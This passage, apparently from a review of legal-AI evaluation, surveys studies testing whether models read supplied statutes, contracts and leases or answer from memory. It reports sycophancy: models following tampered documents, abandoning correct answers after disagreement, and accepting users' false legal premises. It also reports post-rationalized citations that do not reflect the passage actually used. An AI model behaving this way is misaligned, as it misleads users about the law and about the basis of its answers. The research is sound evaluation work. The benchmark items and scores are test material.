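Hints about how the law applies over time helped some models much more than others. On old-law cases, a weak hint raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy from about 14 percent to about 50 percent, and Claude Opus 4.6's from about 2 percent to between 10 and 13 percent. More reasoning without a hint rarely made much difference. These results show models using one remembered rule instead of another, but they don't show how the models would have answered if given the text of the old statute.

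The effect also appears outside law. In atomic chess, a capture blows up the neighbouring pieces, so a good move in ordinary chess can be a terrible one. Co and Konuganti, in *Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess*, chose 200 positions where the best ordinary move is terrible under atomic rules. In these positions, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 lost 2.1 to 4.6 times as much of their chance of winning under atomic rules as under ordinary rules. More reasoning narrowed the gap. Atomic chess may just be harder to play well, so a legal version of this test needs original and changed rules of similar difficulty.

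### Changed numbers in a tax statute

Tax law is well suited to this test because a computer can work out the correct answer after the text is changed. In *Reasoners or Translators?*, Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026) altered material from SARA, a public collection of American tax provisions and cases about invented taxpayers. SARA also includes its statutes and cases in Prolog, a programming language that derives conclusions from rules and facts. When the researchers changed a number in the statute or in a taxpayer's circumstances, they made the same change in the Prolog version and ran it to get the correct answer.

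They gave 12 models the full statutes and two kinds of task. In one, the model decided whether a statement, such as that Alice owes a certain sum, followed from the case and the law. In the other, it calculated the exact tax. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the models, with averages calculated from the published scores. The true/false columns cover the 100 questions that required arithmetic.

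| Model | True/false: original | Statute changed | Statute and case changed | Exact tax: original | Statute changed | Statute and case changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98 | 85 | 73 | 80 | 77 | 74 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99 | 84 | 75 | 81 | 75 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 95 | 84 | 85 | 49 | 30 | 34 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80 | 81 | 84 | 42 | 49 | 32 |
| Average of all 12 | 93 | 83 | 78 | 58 | 56 | 50 |

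Kordjamshidi and colleagues conclude that contamination had substantially inflated the original scores. To estimate contamination, they tested whether each model could pick the original wording of a SARA question from close paraphrases, correcting for any preference for particular answer positions. Their estimates range from 25–29 percent for GPT-4o to 91–92 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had the lowest estimates, and their scores on the true/false questions barely fell when the numbers changed.

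The stronger models' results fit this explanation less well. The nine models that scored 95 percent or more on the original true/false questions all dropped by 11 to 15 points when the statute changed, even though their estimated contamination ranged from about 50 to over 90 percent. Such similar drops suggest that something in the new questions was difficult for all nine, or that part of the answer key didn't match the text.

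Changing only the taxpayers' figures lowered the average as much as changing the statute did, to 83 percent, even though a model that remembered the real tax rules could still have used them. Each false statement in those questions gave a tax only about 1 to 5 percent away from the correct amount, so a small arithmetic error was enough to produce a wrong answer.

The exact-tax task is a better test of whether models read the altered statute. A model that used the old numbers from memory would usually calculate the old tax and get the question wrong. GPT-5 still got 77 percent right, compared with 80 percent under the original statute, and the average over all 12 models fell by only two points. So the best models must have used the new numbers most of the time. Claude Opus 4 is the exception. Its score dropped 19 points when the statute changed, but didn't drop when only the taxpayers' figures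 changed. It may sometimes have used the old numbers, although harder arithmetic with the new ones could also explain the drop.

Kordjamshidi and colleagues also tried a system in which the model only translates the taxpayer's circumstances into Prolog, and a program then applies the statute. With GPT-5, this system scored 95 percent on all four versions of the true/false questions. The researchers recommend such systems as more reliable. But people had already coded the original statute by hand, so the model never had to read it. The answer key came from the same coded rules, which gives this system an advantage wherever the code and the English text disagree.

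### Changed names in court opinions

A researcher can also change details that shouldn't affect the answer. If the model's answers get worse, it may have been relying on those details to recognise the document. *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs* (Arvin, 2025) did this with CaseHOLD, a test of 5,314 passages from American court opinions. Each passage cites another case, and the model must choose which of five summaries describes what that case decided.

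The opinions are public, so a model might get the answer from the name of the cited case. Arvin used GPT-4o-mini to replace the case names with invented ones and change the dates, page numbers and courts in the citations. This altered about 10 percent of a typical passage. GPT-4o's score fell from 0.744 to 0.728 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 88 percent of its answers stayed the same.

This makes it unlikely that GPT-4o relied mainly on recalling cases by name. Arvin calls the result encouraging but not conclusive, and the model could still have recognised the other 90 percent of the passage. The replacements may also have removed useful information, since the court that decided a case can matter in law. Losing that information could account for some of the roughly 640 answers that changed.

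The test can't show that GPT-4o followed the legal argument, because the correct answer was the same before and after the change. In one of Arvin's examples, the passage mentions the Coast Guard and a vessel, and the correct option is the only one that mentions the high seas. All eight models Arvin tested chose that option, but a program might also have chosen it by matching related words.

### Contracts with planted contradictions

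An edit that contradicts the rest of a contract spoils a paired test, but it can be useful when the task is to find the contradiction. *Better Call CLAUSE* (Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) used a Gemini model to plant flaws in contracts from two existing collections, producing more than 7,500 altered contracts. Each flaw is an ambiguity, an omission, a misused term, a broken structure or a direct inconsistency. Each of these five types can make the contract either inconsistent with itself or in conflict with the law, which gives ten kinds of flaw.

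Four models first had to say whether a contract contained any discrepancy. On the larger collection, where about half the test contracts were altered, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged over 90 percent of the altered ones. But its overall accuracy was 47 to 50 percent, no better than guessing, because it reported a problem in almost every contract.

GPT-4o-mini did even worse, at 32 to 36 percent. Its published scores imply that it flagged around half of the altered contracts and more than 80 percent of the originals. A model that paid no attention to the text would score about 50 percent, so something else must have lowered its score. Real contracts contain mistakes of their own, but the scoring treats every original as flawless. This may explain many of the false alarms, but not why the model flagged originals more often than altered contracts.

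The models also had to explain the flaws they found. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was one of the four models tested, graded the explanations from 0 to 5. Average scores were about 4 for clarity but never above 2.6 for completeness. When the flaw conflicted with a law, the best model named the right law less than 14 percent of the time.

These figures are somewhat uncertain because lawyers did not check the flaws in the individual contracts. A Gemini model checked the edits, and three language-technology researchers then reviewed a sample and accepted 98.6 percent of it. One legal expert confirmed that the categories of flaws were realistic. The four models tested are also much weaker than those of 2026.

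Finding an unspecified flaw is a different skill from answering a question about a particular clause. A model could correctly answer every question about entry and notice and still miss a contradiction between page 3 and page 20. *CLAUSE* doesn't test whether prior knowledge causes such failures, because it never asks the same question about both the original and the altered clause.

### When the text outweighs prior knowledge

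In some experiments, models follow the supplied text so readily that the researchers treat it as a fault. For *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026), Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues wrote 1,127 four-option questions about how one piece of EU legislation affects another, for instance by repealing it. Models answered with no documents, with the correct documents, and with documents that another model had altered to point towards a wrong answer. The altering model changed details such as dates and exceptions, but did not state the wrong answer outright.

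| Model | No documents | Correct documents | Misleading documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 50.1% | 86.1% | 20.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 53.9% | 88.4% | 13.7% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% |

The last column counts answers as correct if they match the original documents. A model that ignored the alterations would have kept its score from the middle column, and one that was just confused would have scored about 25 percent. Most models scored below 25 percent, so the altered text must have steered them away from the original answer, even though the prompt allowed them to disregard text that seemed misleading.

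Molfetta and colleagues call this sycophancy and warn that larger models are more prone to it, although the trend is uneven. It is dangerous if someone has tampered with the document or a search system has found an outdated law. But it is the right behaviour when a tenant asks about a genuine lease, because it lets an unusual clause correct the model's expectations.

*Silicon Formalism* (2026) reports that GPT followed a supplied legal rule more often than human judges did. The rule determines which state's law governs a dispute over an injury, based on which state has the most significant relationship to the event and the parties. The article suggests that GPT may have learned to do this from legal texts, which tend to describe judges as simply following the law. Since the rule is well known, the result doesn't show what GPT would do with a rule that went against its training.

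Jeripity Venkata measured such conflicts directly with 450 factual questions, mostly about films and other creative works. In each prompt, one sentence before the question gave a wrong answer, such as the name of a different director. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated the wrong answer 99.1 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 98.4 percent.

The models followed the text less often when they had already answered from memory. When Jeripity Venkata first asked the question alone and then presented the sentence as a new source that disagreed, the rates fell to 85.1 percent for Claude and 84.0 percent for GPT-5.5. For the most popular third of the subjects, they fell to about 71 percent. DeepSeek V3 switched to the text's answer only 53 percent of the time overall. Someone who asks a chatbot about landlords' rights and pastes in the lease only after getting an answer creates a similar situation.

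These high rates are consistent with Doyle and Tucker's results. A sentence naming a film's director answers the question in almost the same words, so the model only has to repeat it. Applying a legal rule takes several steps, and the model can substitute a more familiar rule at any of them.

Researchers have looked for other signs of whether a model will follow the text or what it learned in training. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) lists two from earlier work: how familiar the subject is from training and how firmly the text states its claim. According to Jeripity Venkata, firm wording made models follow the text more in controlled experiments but made little difference with real documents.

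*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), based on a conference keynote, reports that models resisted new text more when it concerned facts that change over time or that people dispute than when it concerned stable facts. Whether a fact was changeable or disputed predicted resistance better than popularity did. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect with a rougher measure, how often people edit a subject's entry in the database Wikidata, but those questions were mainly about stable facts. Legal rules change and differ between states, so the keynote's result may be the better guide to law.

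### Instructions to use only the text

Many people tell a model to answer only from the document. In Jeripity Venkata's experiment, all five models gave the document's answer essentially every time in a set of 100 questions when given the instruction "Based ONLY on the following document". Claude and GPT-5.5 had little room to improve. Llama 4 Maverick benefited more, since without the instruction it had followed the text only 72 percent of the time on the most popular subjects.

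The opposite instruction had a larger effect. When the prompt told the models to use their own knowledge, with the same false sentence still included, Claude and GPT-5.5 repeated it only 6 to 8 percent of the time, while DeepSeek V3 repeated it 71 percent of the time. Asking a model for its own view of a lease may therefore make it rely less on the lease itself.

*The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (Canedo, 2026) tested how the instruction affects answers when the right information is missing. Six models answered 125 questions about facts in Wikidata, under either a strict prompt that limited them to the supplied facts or a permissive one that let them add their own knowledge. The scores run from 0 to 1 and give partial credit for overlapping words.

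| Facts in the prompt | Permissive prompt | Strict prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.299 | 0.035 |
| Facts about something else | 0.231 | 0.005 |

Under the permissive prompt, the models kept answering from memory even when the supplied facts were about something else. The strict prompt almost eliminated correct answers from memory. This is useful if a search system has failed to find the relevant clause, because a model that follows the instruction won't substitute what leases usually say. A score near zero doesn't show whether the models said that the information was missing or gave a wrong answer taken from the irrelevant facts.

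Canedo could not determine whether the strict prompt does harm when the supplied facts are correct, because that prompt also required answers in a fixed format. Which prompt scored better depended on how the scoring program handled that format.

The instruction also matters in a withheld-document test, which should use the same prompt with and without the document. Canedo first used the strict prompt with the facts and a permissive one without them, and the facts appeared to lower scores on the harder questions. When both runs used the strict prompt, the facts no longer appeared to lower scores, and Canedo retracted the finding.

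In legal work, the instruction can also exclude knowledge that the user needs. If a lease allows the landlord to enter without notice but a local statute forbids it, a model that uses only the lease will report the clause correctly but omit the statute.

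## Rewording the question while the document stays the same

A tenant might ask a model "Must my landlord give notice before entering?" or "My landlord has to give notice, right?" The lease is the same, so the answer should be too. In a rewording test, the researcher keeps the document fixed and changes only the question. If the answer changes, either a cue in the wording influenced the model or its answers are erratic.

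### Writing versions with the same meaning

The researcher starts with a neutral question about one clause, determines the correct answer, and then writes versions of the question that each change one feature. The versions below concern a lease that requires the landlord, Alder Homes, to give 24 hours' notice.

| Feature changed | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Must the landlord give notice before entering? | Yes |
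| Company name | Must Alder Homes give notice before entering? | Yes |
| Leading phrase | The landlord must give notice before entering, right? | Yes |
| Yes/no polarity | May the landlord enter without notice? | No |
| Party asking | I'm the landlord. Must I give notice before entering? | Yes |
| Built-in assumption | Why does the lease let the landlord enter without notice? | It doesn't |

The researcher compares what the answers mean, so "yes" to the first question and "no" to the polarity version count as the same answer. A second reader, ideally a lawyer, should check that the versions are equivalent, because replacing "must" with "should" can change a legal question. If one version added both a name and a leading phrase, the researcher couldn't tell which had changed the answer.

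Leading questions should be asked in versions that suggest opposite answers. A model that says "yes" to both "The landlord must give notice, right?" and "The landlord can enter without notice, right?" contradicts itself about the same lease.

### Telling a cue from instability

A cue in the question shifts a model's answers in one direction rather than scattering them as instability does. Suppose a researcher asks two models whether each of 100 leases requires notice, and half of the leases do. Each model answers the neutral question twice, then a version ending in "right?". In this invented example, each model changes 20 answers when "right?" is added.

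| | Model influenced by the cue | Unstable model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that changed when the neutral question was repeated | 4 | 20 |
| Changed from "no" to "yes" after adding "right?" | 18 | 11 |
| Changed from "yes" to "no" after adding "right?" | 2 | 9 |
| Net movement towards "yes" | +16 | +2 |

McNemar's test gives (18 − 2)² / 20 = 12.8 for the first model, which is very unlikely to be due to chance, and 0.2 for the second. The second model changes just as many answers when the question stays the same, so the phrase has no visible effect on it.

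Accuracy alone could miss the cue, because answers that become right can cancel out answers that become wrong.

The net figure can also mislead, because a cue may push answers in different directions on different questions. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) presented GPT-4.1 with everyday disputes, such as one about cleaning up after cooking, and switched which side the user called "mine". On average, the switch moved the model's preference towards the user's side by 9.34 on a log-odds scale, enough to raise the chance of siding with one party from about 1 percent to about 99 percent in an evenly balanced dispute. But in some disputes GPT-4.1 leaned against the user. Researchers can detect such opposing effects by asking every version of every question many times, because a cue will move the same question the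 same way each time.

Purushothama and colleagues found that models' verdicts were very inconsistent when they reworded the questions but kept the insurance clauses fixed. They asked 15 models about 138 claims in nine ways, including "yes or no?", "no or yes?" and versions with negatives. Only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and claim produced the same verdict under all nine wordings. GPT-4 was among the steadier models, but it gave the same verdict under at least eight wordings for only 68 of the 138 claims.

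Some of those wordings, such as asking whether the model disagrees that someone is not covered, are hard for people too. But when the researchers excluded the four most disruptive wordings, the other five all led to the same answer only 33 percent of the time. The models were mostly older ones with little training after pretraining, so current chatbots may be more consistent.

However, a model can give consistent answers without reading the clause. With the basic yes/no wording, one Llama model answered "not covered" for all 138 claims. A model that did this under every wording would pass a rewording test, and the problem would show only when the clause or the claim was changed.

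### A two-by-two test of company names

Kolt's company-name regression did not show whether a name in the question triggers recall or helps the model find the right sentence. A researcher could distinguish these explanations by asking each question four times, with and without the name, both with and without the document. The invented scores below show what each explanation predicts.

| | Name triggers recall | Name helps find the passage |
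|---|---|---|
| No document, no name in question | 55% | 55% |
| No document, name in question | 70% | 55% |
| Document, no name in question | 85% | 77% |
| Document, name in question | 86% | 87% |

The runs without the document test recall because there is no passage to find. In the recall column, the name adds 15 points without the document and only 1 point with it, because the document already supplies most of the answers. In the other column, the name adds nothing without the document and 10 points with it. If the name added 15 points in both cases, recall alone could explain the results.

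The document should keep the company's name in both runs, so that a name in the question has something to match. But the name in the document could then trigger recall even when the question omits it. To check for this, a further run can replace the real name with an invented one in both the question and the document. The invented name still helps with matching, but it can't trigger recall of memorised terms.

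Naming the company might also raise a model's score without the document because of general expectations about that kind of company. A model that has never seen Netflix's terms can still infer from the name that the question is about a subscription service. A researcher could test this by replacing "Netflix" with "a large video-streaming service". If the description raises the score as much as the name does, the gain is not evidence that the model remembers the particular contract.

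The experiment needs a fair number of questions. With 200 questions, if adding the name changes whether the model is right on one in five, the standard error of each name effect is √(0.20 / 200), or about 3.2 points. If the two effects vary independently, the standard error of the difference between them is about 4.5 points, so a difference of less than about 9 points could easily be luck.

### Yes/no questions and acquiescence bias

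People answering surveys tend to agree with statements regardless of their content, which psychologists call acquiescence bias. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, looked for the same tendency in five models. All nine tasks used legal texts, though some tested language more than law. Seven tasks were in English, one in German and one in Polish.

Braun kept each text the same and asked about it in five ways. The neutral wording offered two options, such as "valid" or "void". The other four were questions along the lines of "Is the clause valid?", "Do you agree that it is valid?", "Don't you agree that it is valid?" and "Do you disagree that it is valid?" A model with acquiescence bias would choose "valid" more often when asked to agree that the clause is valid.

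In English, by contrast, switching from two options to a plain yes/no question increased the number of answers equivalent to the second option by 31 to 203 percent. The table converts Braun's counts into shares of the 3,394 English questions.

| Model | Second option: neutral wording | "Is it…?" | "Do you agree…?" | "Do you disagree…?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 41% | 33% | 59% |
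| Mistral Small 24B | 20% | 62% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 12% | 29% | 25% | 53% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 48% | 63% | 62% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 63% | 58% | 57% |

Braun concludes that the models are biased towards the word "no", whether it signals agreement or disagreement. The last column doesn't support this, because answering "yes" to "Do you disagree?" corresponds to choosing the second option. Llama 3.1 8B chose the first option 2,915 times under the neutral wording, so if it were consistent it would have said "no" to this question 2,915 times, but it did so only 1,390 times. Braun reports an increase because the comparison is with the 479 times the model chose the second option under the neutral wording. All five models said "no" to "Do you disagree?" less often than their neutral answers implied.

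A tendency to reject whatever description the question offers fits the English results better than a bias towards the word "no" does. The neutral wording may also have contributed, because it listed the option that later became "yes" first, and some models tend to choose the first option.

In German and Polish, the wording also affected the answers, but in no consistent direction. The plain yes/no question changed the number of second-option answers by −24 to +220 percent in German and −29 to +536 percent in Polish.

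More "no" answers sometimes improved accuracy. In one task about confidentiality clauses, Mistral had wrongly answered "yes" 40 times under the neutral wording, so answering "no" more often helped. On clauses that restrict competition, Llama 3.3 70B had made only nine such mistakes, and answering "no" more often made it less accurate.

### Leading phrases in newer models

Braun turned only one option from each pair into a yes/no question. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) points out that this design can't separate a preference for a word from a tendency to agree or disagree. Parikh asked 106 models about both options in 20 everyday choices, such as naming a cat Luna or Willow and renting or buying a home. Neither option was correct, and asking about both cancelled out any consistent preference for one.

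On average, the models said "yes" to "Is Luna the better choice?" 48 percent of the time. Agreement fell to 41 percent for "Luna is the better choice, right?" and rose to 68 percent for "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" When the user wrote "I've settled on Luna" before asking the neutral question, agreement rose by 24 points on average, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models.

Newer models often agreed less when the question ended with "right?". The phrase raised agreement by 4 points in GPT-3.5 Turbo but lowered it by 28 in GPT-6.1 Sol. For Claude, the effect went from +7 points in Claude 3 Haiku to −39 in Sonnet 5.5. The phrase still affects these newer models, because a model that resisted leading questions by ignoring it would agree equally often with or without it.

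The size of the effect also depends on the neutral question. When the neutral question was "Should I go with Luna?", models said "yes" 71 percent of the time, and the "right?" wording lowered agreement by an average of 17 points instead of 7. A rewording test should therefore use more than one neutral version.

Parikh also replaced "yes" and "no" with the letters A and B, and varied which letter meant which. The 16-point rise in Qwen 2.5 72B disappeared, which suggests the rise came from a tendency to answer "yes". Of 49 models whose agreement had clearly fallen, 48 still had lower agreement with the letters.

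These questions had no right answer and came with no document, so the effects may be much smaller when a clause clearly answers the question. But a tenant who writes "I've decided I can leave early. Does the lease allow it?" uses the kind of wording that increased agreement in nearly every model.

### Questions from people without lawyers

About three-quarters of the roughly 20 million civil cases filed each year in American state courts involve at least one party without a lawyer. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, argue that legal benchmarks are weak evidence of how well models serve such people. In a benchmark, an expert has already picked out the relevant facts and asked a clear question, whereas someone without a lawyer may leave out a crucial fact or bury it in a long story.

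They tested part of this argument on LEXam, a set of 4,886 questions from 340 law exams (*LEXAM*, 2025). They gave 100 of its English multiple-choice questions to three small OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini. In one experiment, they added a typing error every four, three or two words. In another, they put 10 or 30 sentences about beautiful scenery on each side of the question, or scattered them through it.

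Accuracy generally fell and the ranking of the models changed, though more typing errors did not always lower accuracy further. Lou and Shin show the scores only in charts and describe the experiment as a primer, not firm evidence. With 100 questions, a few answers can reverse the order of two models with similar scores.

The experiment is more a test of instability than of cues, because neither typing errors nor scenery favours a particular answer. The changes also didn't always preserve the meaning. In the paper's printed example, "on demand of Katrina" became "no demand fo Katrina", which a careful reader could misunderstand. Because the exam questions came without a source document, the results don't show whether messy wording makes a model worse at using a contract.

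### Mistaken assumptions in the question

Lou and Shin are most concerned that a model will accept a user's mistaken legal assumption and build its answer on it, but their experiment didn't test this. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) gives the example of asking why Justice Ginsburg dissented from the US Supreme Court's same-sex marriage decision, when she actually joined the majority. The paper marks down both a model that invents a reason for the dissent and one that refuses to discuss the case without a citation, because neither corrects the mistake.

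Some current models are good at rejecting false assumptions. Arena, a website that compares AI models, reports results for BullshitBench v2, which asks 100 nonsensical questions in professional language about law, medicine, finance, physics and software. Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly rejected 91 percent of them, compared with 48 percent for GPT-5.4, 37 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2 percent for GPT-4o-mini. More reasoning did not reliably help. The scores cover all five fields rather than law alone, and Sonnet 4.6 was one of the three models that graded the answers. Because the questions are incoherent, they also don't test plausible mistakes, such as one a tenant might make about notice periods.

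A model may be less likely to correct a user's false assumption when the user asks it to do a task. For example, a user might ask for a letter "citing the 30 days' notice my lease requires" when the lease requires 60. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) reports that routine task requests suppress corrections, although only 12 of its false premises concerned law.

Models may also give up a correct answer when the user objects to it. *Resistant to Lawyers, Defeated by Disagreement*, another ICML paper, used 180 questions about American law, including some on contract clauses. In one result, the correct answer held through a series of challenges on fewer than 7 percent of items. Most correct answers changed after ordinary disagreement, before the user claimed any professional credentials.

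The most realistic test used clients with mistaken beliefs about real disputes. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) turned 461 Chinese and American court cases into simulated consultations. In each one, a model interviewed a client, played by another model, and then wrote a legal memo. The client knew only their own side, and graders compared the memo with the court's findings.

GPT-5.5 did best of the 26 models. Its memos covered 84 percent of the relevant facts but handled only 58 percent correctly. Handling a fact correctly included correcting the client's version where the court had rejected it. In a dispute over performance pay, Claude Opus 4.6 covered 95 percent of the facts and made no unsupported claims, but handled only 10 percent correctly. It accepted the client's theory that the employer had underpaid wages without checking whether the contract or company policy promised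 the bonus.

Zhang and colleagues also ran every case with four kinds of client. Models did worse with clients who deferred to them or were reluctant to talk than with cooperative ones. Their performance fell much less with clients who challenged them. The deferential and reluctant clients also volunteered less information, so tone may not explain the worse results.

The low scores don't show how much the clients' mistaken beliefs lowered performance, since these cases are difficult even without those beliefs. To measure that, a researcher would have to repeat each consultation with a client who gives the same facts but has no theory about the law.

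## Checking whether the cited passage supports the answer

The tests so far compare scores over many questions. A tenant with one lease and one answer can't make that comparison, but can ask the model which clause it relies on and look that clause up. Suppose the tenant asks how much notice to give before moving out, and the model replies "60 days" and quotes clause 14: "The Tenant shall give sixty days' written notice."

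### Four checks on one answer

The tenant should first check whether the model received the whole lease. Some products cut off long files, and a scanned page may be an image with no text the model can use. The software around a model may also set a limit below the model's advertised capacity. For example, *Can Small Models Reason About Legal Documents?* (Vaddi, 2026) limited nine models to 8,192 tokens each, although several could have taken 128,000.

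One way to test whether the model is reading the lease is to add a made-up sentence near the end of a copy, such as "The caretaker's cat is called Pemberton", and ask for the cat's name. The model can't know this from training. The lease's own closing words are a worse test, because most leases end similarly. But a correct reply shows only that the added sentence reached the model for that question. A product that uses retrieval may find that sentence when the tenant asks about the cat, but still miss clause 14 when the tenant asks about notice. If the product displays the passages it retrieved, the tenant should check those too.

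Next, the tenant should check that the quoted clause exists by searching the original file for a few distinctive words from the quotation instead of asking the model to confirm it. Line breaks and hyphens can make the search miss a match, so it is worth looking under the clause number before concluding that the model invented the text.

If the clause exists, it must also support the answer. Clause 14 might apply only after the first year, or only to a tenant who wants to leave early. Microsoft's section 9j promises notice only of price changes, so a model could quote it perfectly in support of the wrong answer.

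The last check is whether something else in the lease overrides clause 14. The lease may define "days" as working days, a schedule may set a different period for this flat, or a later clause may begin "Notwithstanding clause 14". The tenant can search for the clause number, the word "notice" and any capitalised term in the quotation, and should read any amendments. Local law may also override the lease, and searching the lease won't show this.

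This check is the hardest because the model's answer doesn't show what it left out. *GPBAM* (Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) asked 32 models to write full legal opinions on German public-law exam cases. On average, the models cited 14.5 provisions where the reference solution cited 52. A little over half of the provisions they cited were also in the solution, but they cited only 16 percent of the solution's provisions. A reader who looked up only the citations in those opinions would have missed most of the relevant law, though a question about a lease involves far fewer rules than a German exam case.

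### Deleting the passage and asking again

An answer that passes all four checks has good support, even if the model didn't use clause 14 to produce it. The simplest way to test whether the model used the clause is to delete it from a copy of the lease and repeat the question in a new conversation, since the old one still contains the clause and the first answer. Each version needs several runs, in case the answer varies by chance.

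| Answer after deleting clause 14 | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| "The lease doesn't say" | The model needed clause 14 |
| "30 days" | The model had used clause 14, and now fills the gap with what leases usually say |
| "60 days", citing a schedule | A second passage says the same |
| "60 days", citing nothing relevant | The model is using prior knowledge, or a repetition the tenant has overlooked |

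An unchanged answer is hard to interpret because the model may have read the original period elsewhere in the document. The tenant should first search for "60" and "sixty" and delete every other mention of the period, including those in headings and any summary on the first page. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, overlooked this kind of repetition at first. They changed dates in the passages they gave to models to see whether the answers would change, but left the passages' titles alone. A model could then read the original year in a title such as "2016 Summer Olympics" and seem to be answering from memory. In 31 to 95 percent of the cases they had first attributed to memory, the true value was still visible in a title or in the question. Correcting this roughly halved their estimates.

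Deleting the cited passage may not change the correct answer to a yes/no question. Suppose a clause says the landlord has no duty to repaint the flat, and the tenant asks whether the lease requires the landlord to repaint. Without the clause, the lease still doesn't require it, so the correct answer is "no" either way.

If the model still answers "60 days" after the tenant has removed every repetition, it must now be relying on prior knowledge or a guess, but it may have used clause 14 the first time. The deletion test only shows what the model does without the clause, just as a question-only score only shows what a model can do without the document.

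Changing the clause is more informative than deleting it. If the tenant changes 60 days to 75 and the model answers "75 days", it used the clause. Abbas and colleagues compared the two approaches on questions about facts from Wikipedia. They first changed a number, usually a date, in the supplied passages and recorded whether each model gave the new value or the original. They then tested whether deletion could identify answers that came from memory, by measuring how much removing each passage lowered an answer's probability.

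Abbas and colleagues scored each method on pairs of answers, one from memory and one from the passages, by counting how often it correctly identified which was which. Random guessing would score 50 percent. Deleting passages one at a time scored 54 to 67 percent, depending on the model. The researchers explain that when a passage is deleted, the model can often get the same answer from another passage or from memory, so the deletion has little effect whichever source the model used originally.

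The new value should be plausible. When Abbas and colleagues moved dates by 2 to 5 years, the model Qwen2.5-7B kept the original value in 4.6 percent of cases, compared with 16.3 percent when they moved dates by 120 to 200 years. Likewise, if a tenant changed sixty days to six thousand, the model might ignore the clause only because the number was absurd.

Deleting the passage is still useful for finding out what the model does when the lease doesn't answer the question. If it answers "30 days" without any warning, the tenant learns that the model will fill a gap with a standard term.

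### Finding a citation after the answer

A model can quote a passage correctly without having based its answer on it. When the citation comes at the end of a sentence, the model has already written the answer and can choose whichever passage best matches it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls this post-rationalization. It defines a citation as correct if the passage supports the statement, and faithful if the passage also influenced the statement.

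Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested how easily a model's citation can change. They gave a small open model five passages and asked who played the Joker in the film *The Dark Knight*. The model correctly named Heath Ledger and cited the passage about him. They then added four words of that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of a plot summary of a Batman television episode and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the passage about Ledger was still there.

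On two sets of questions about Wikipedia passages, planting four words moved the citation in 14 to 15 percent of cases. The rate was 9 percent on a third set and 3 percent on passages from the web. Three other models, trained further with rewards for correct final answers, did no better overall.

This experiment shows that matching words can determine which passage a model cites. It doesn't show that the answer came from memory, since the model may have read the passage about Ledger both times and then cited the wrong one. The planted words also put part of the answer in the plot summary, so the new citation is a little less unreasonable than it looks.

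Abbas and colleagues' altered passages give more direct evidence about memory. Across six small open models, between 1.2 and 15.7 percent of answers kept the original value even though every supplied passage had been altered. In the four larger models, 89 to 100 percent of these answers from memory carried a citation, about the same share as for answers from the passages, so readers could not use the presence of a citation to judge where an answer came from. The rate of answers from memory tended to rise with size among the five Qwen models, but the largest had only 14 billion parameters, so the rate in current leading models could be quite different.

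The same experiment shows that a model that can answer without the text may still follow the text when it is provided. Qwen2.5-7B could give the original value without any passages for 220 of the claims. When it had the altered passages, it followed them on 191 of those 220 claims, or 87 percent. Judging only by its ability to answer without the text would therefore badly overestimate how often it ignored the text.

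Abbas and colleagues also tried automatic checkers, programs that judge whether a passage supports a statement. These did no better than chance at identifying which answers came from memory. The researchers argue that such checks are bound to fail because a model answering from memory will cite a passage that agrees with it. That is true of ordinary documents, where memory and text usually agree, but it doesn't explain the failure here, because none of the passages Qwen2.5-7B cited for its 35 answers from memory contained the value in the answer. A person who looked for the value would have caught all 35. Tenants should therefore do the third check themselves rather than leave it to a second program.

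### Right answers with the wrong authority

A legal answer usually cites an authority, such as the article of a code that governs the case. In *Knowing the Form, Not the Function*, Liao (2026) scored the answer and the cited authority together, using 238 four-option questions from Taiwan's bar exam, each with a known answer and governing provision. Four models answered every question five times. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning but not citations, which the models mostly gave anyway.

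The table shows the share of all responses that chose the correct option, and the share that did so without citing the governing provision.

| Model | Civil law: correct | Civil law: correct, provision missed | Criminal law: correct | Criminal law: correct, provision missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 71.3% | 63.1% | 64.0% | 42.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42.5% | 40.5% | 46.0% | 27.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 37.1% | 32.7% | 44.5% | 27.0% |
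| Qwen3.6 Flash | 74.7% | 33.6% | 68.8% | 24.0% |

Gemma got the most credit for correct answers that cited the wrong authority or none. On civil law, 63.1 of its 71.3 points came from answers that missed the governing provision, which is 88 percent of its correct answers. An ordinary benchmark would have counted all of these answers as fully correct.

A missed provision here can mean that the model cited nothing, which is less misleading than citing the wrong article. Among these civil-law responses, Gemma cited nothing in about a third and Llama in about three in ten, while the other two models nearly always cited something. Depending on the model and subject, 18 to 41 percent of all responses gave a correct answer but cited only other provisions.

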